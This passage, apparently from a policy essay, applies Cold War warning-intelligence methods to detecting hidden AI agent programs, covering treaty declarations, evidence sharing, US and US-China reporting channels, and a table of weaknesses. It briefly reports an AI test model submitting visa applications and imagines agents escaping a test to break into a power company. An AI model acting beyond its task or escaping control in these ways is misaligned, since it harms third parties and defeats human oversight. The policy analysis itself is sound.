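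The agreement could also require everyone to declare practice environments and long tests, so that lawful and unlawful work no longer looked the same. An undeclared test would then break the rules whatever its purpose, and analysts would not have to work out why it was run. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that an agreement could define a state's refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself. Declarations would produce their own false alarms when honest companies forgot to file them, but a missing form is easier to resolve than a dispute about intentions. Required declarations are probably the best answer to the base-rate problem, although they depend on the terms of the agreement, which the compilers of an indicator list do not control.

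### Who would put the evidence together?

In the Cold War, most reports reached analysts through government embassies, attachés and listening stations. Much of the evidence for an agent program would start in private hands. A chipmaker may know that a shipment never arrived, a vendor may know that a customer keeps asking for harder tasks, and a hospital may know that something broke into its network. None of them is looking for a forbidden program, and the vendor will probably welcome the business. All of them also have commercial secrets to protect, and what each knows is weak evidence until someone compares it with what the others know. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed to compare only two sets of records, and they were able to because OpenAI checked its own records and contacted Hugging Face.

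The evidence is also split between countries. The chips may have disappeared in one while the task writers live in another. Allies can exchange such reports, but rivals who had signed the same agreement would hesitate, because a report often reveals how an intelligence service got its information. Baker and colleagues note that outsiders find it hard to verify a conclusion based on national intelligence, so other parties might not believe even a well-founded accusation if its source remained secret.

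The United States began to organize part of this work in October 2026. President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force," using his preferred name for AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

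This should help the government trace incidents like the July intrusion sooner. But the system resembles a watch center for accidents. It relies on developers to report trouble with systems they admit to having, and an organization with a secret program would not report it. As Stan describes it, the system is for the AI companies, so vendors, landlords and former employees would need another way to reach the government.

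The Justice Department has since announced a task force of its own, which includes the FBI. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate the department's cases involving AI and serve as its main point of contact with Clayton's group. A named contact should reduce the risk Grabo described, that everyone assumes somebody else has all the information. But two bodies with different purposes can still classify the same report differently. Prosecutors might treat a smuggled shipment of chips as a crime to punish, while a warning analyst would ask which other shipments had gone missing that month.

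Software should make some of this work easier, because it can read far more reports than analysts could in 1973, and it could maintain the kind of chronology that Grabo's colleagues rarely had time for. But people would have to check its work, as METR's investigators found, and it can't connect a report to others if the report's owner never shared it.

Analysts would bring preconceptions to this evidence, as they did in 1973. One might be that a rival cannot build good agents without the best chips. TechRadar quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in developing their own chips and the systems around them. He may be right, but an analyst could easily go on to conclude that China has no serious agent program. This would resemble the Israeli argument that Egypt would not attack without long-range bombers. In both cases, analysts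 assume that the other side needs what their own side would want. A program that began with a strong lawful model might need fewer chips than they expect.

The opposite preconception is equally possible. Someone might argue that agents are too valuable for any government to give up, so a lack of evidence proves that a rival is hiding its program well. Analysts made this mistake about Iraq in 2002. Different offices in the same government could even hold opposite preconceptions.

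A state with a hidden program would also try to encourage the belief that suited it. Lauren Cho argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) that American analysts rely on observable indicators and fixed assumptions, and that North Korea gains time by manipulating what they can see. An agent program offers similar opportunities for deception, since the most natural cover story, that the staff are testing tools, would often be true of part of the work. Changing a project's name also costs far less than building dummy aircraft. However, a program might have to keep its story consistent for years, through staff departures and repeated interviews, while Egypt's cover story for its attack had to last only about a week. Analysts who kept old statements and compared them with new ones would therefore have a better chance of detecting the deception than the Israelis had.

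### Who would receive the warning, and would they act?

Grabo's analysts knew who should receive their warnings, even if they could not always reach those people. For undeclared agent programs, the recipient would depend on an agreement that does not yet exist. It might be the signatory governments or an international inspectorate. For now, the closest equivalent in the United States is Clayton's task force.

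The task force has some advantages over the National Indications Center, which had nobody at the top of the system to argue for its views. The task force's chairman runs the intelligence community. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to the president and his chief of staff. The task force has also told AI companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated."

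But the task force has a stake in what it hears. Trump gave it the job of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence." Clayton told a newspaper that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. At its first official meeting, the group agreed to commission a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, Stan writes. The group's own report on what the government should do is due in mid-February 2027.

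An official with that assignment would probably not treat all warnings alike. He might ask for more proof that an American company was secretly breaking an agreement, because that would threaten the lead he was supposed to protect, but too readily accept a report that China was doing so, because that would be a reason to move faster. The Justice Department's task force has similar priorities, since its memorandum emphasizes protecting American leadership and names foreign states among those who might misuse AI. If the hidden program belonged to the Pentagon, the companies would be reporting to a system that a Pentagon official had built. Clayton and Michael might handle such cases scrupulously, but the published arrangements don't require an outsider to check.

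Other recipients would also have a stake in whether a warning was true. A company's directors would be reluctant to learn that their most valuable project was illegal. A government that had praised an agreement would not want to announce its failure, while one that had always opposed it would be eager to announce it. Johnson had hoped to announce arms talks in August 1968, but the warning he received concerned an army whose actions would show within hours whether it was right. Officials who did not want to believe a warning about an AI program could keep asking for more evidence for years.

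The United States and China are also creating a way to tell each other about AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on it in September 2026, along with a regular dialogue about AI. A few days later, on 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology, Cybernews reports. Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, the investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the text defined an "incident" and "who sits at each end." EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public answer to either question, or to what should happen after an alert. After the Shenzhen meeting, both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best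 option to contain chip row*.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack, and a quick message from Washington could help correct that. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, had this kind of case in mind when he called a hotline a step in the right direction. Like better communication during Able Archer, it would be meant to stop one side from acting on a false alarm.

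The channel between Washington and Beijing would do little about hidden programs. As Bessent described it, each government would notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, so a government with a hidden program would have to report on itself. The channel might still help indirectly. If a stray agent turned up in a third country, Washington could ask Beijing whether it was Chinese, and a denial that later proved false would be strong evidence of something worse than an accident.

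Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that people often suggest the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up such centers. The centers passed on notifications that arms control treaties required, so the staff knew what to send and what a missing message might mean. The AI channel has no such treaty, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions, but TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

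Even a clear right to act may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. By the mid-2020s no member had done so, although several had publicly accused others of cheating. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish, and it may have to accept one in return.

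The remedy may be to take the decision away from people who have reasons to avoid it. The parties could agree in advance that a certain number of indications automatically leads to an interview, and further indications to an inspection. No minister would then have to accuse anyone, and the 12 organizations in the earlier example would be next on the inspectors' schedule. Someone would still have to decide what to do if the inspectors found a program, and Wasil and colleagues leave how to respond to violations for later work.

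### How the weaknesses compare

Some of the Cold War method's weaknesses would be worse in a search for undeclared agent programs, and others milder. The comparison below assumes an agreement that allows tools and forbids general agents.

| Weakness | For AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy can skip steps on the list | Worse | A strong lawful tool may need little further work to become an agent |
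| The list goes out of date | Worse | Methods change within months, and a ban would end the open work from which compilers learn |
| Large equipment escapes notice | Milder | Few companies make AI chips, and big data centers use a great deal of power |
| The decisive activity leaves few outside traces | Worse | A program can run inside a declared data center |
| Lawful activity looks the same | Worse | Tool developers need similar staff, chips and tests, and their work does not end on a fixed date as an exercise does |
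| Most alarms are false because real cases are rare | Similar | The base rate is even less certain, but an inspection costs much less than a mobilization |
| Analysts have no record of past cases to learn from | Worse | No rule against agents exists, so nobody has yet broken one |
| Reports are too numerous to read | Milder | Software can sort and compare them, though people must check its work |
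| Preconceptions decide what reports mean | Similar | Analysts may believe that a rival is too far behind to cheat, or that it is certain to |
| The other side deceives | Similar | A false label is cheap, but the story may have to last for years |
| Different offices hold different evidence | Worse | Much of it belongs to companies in several countries, which have little reason to share it |
| The recipient does not want to believe the warning | Worse | Likely recipients also want to win the competition, and no event forces them to decide |
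| A response to a false alarm makes things worse | Milder | An inspection is less provocative than moving an army, although a false accusation could restart a race |
| The warning comes too late | Depends on the program | Training a new agent takes time, but converting a permitted tool may take very little |
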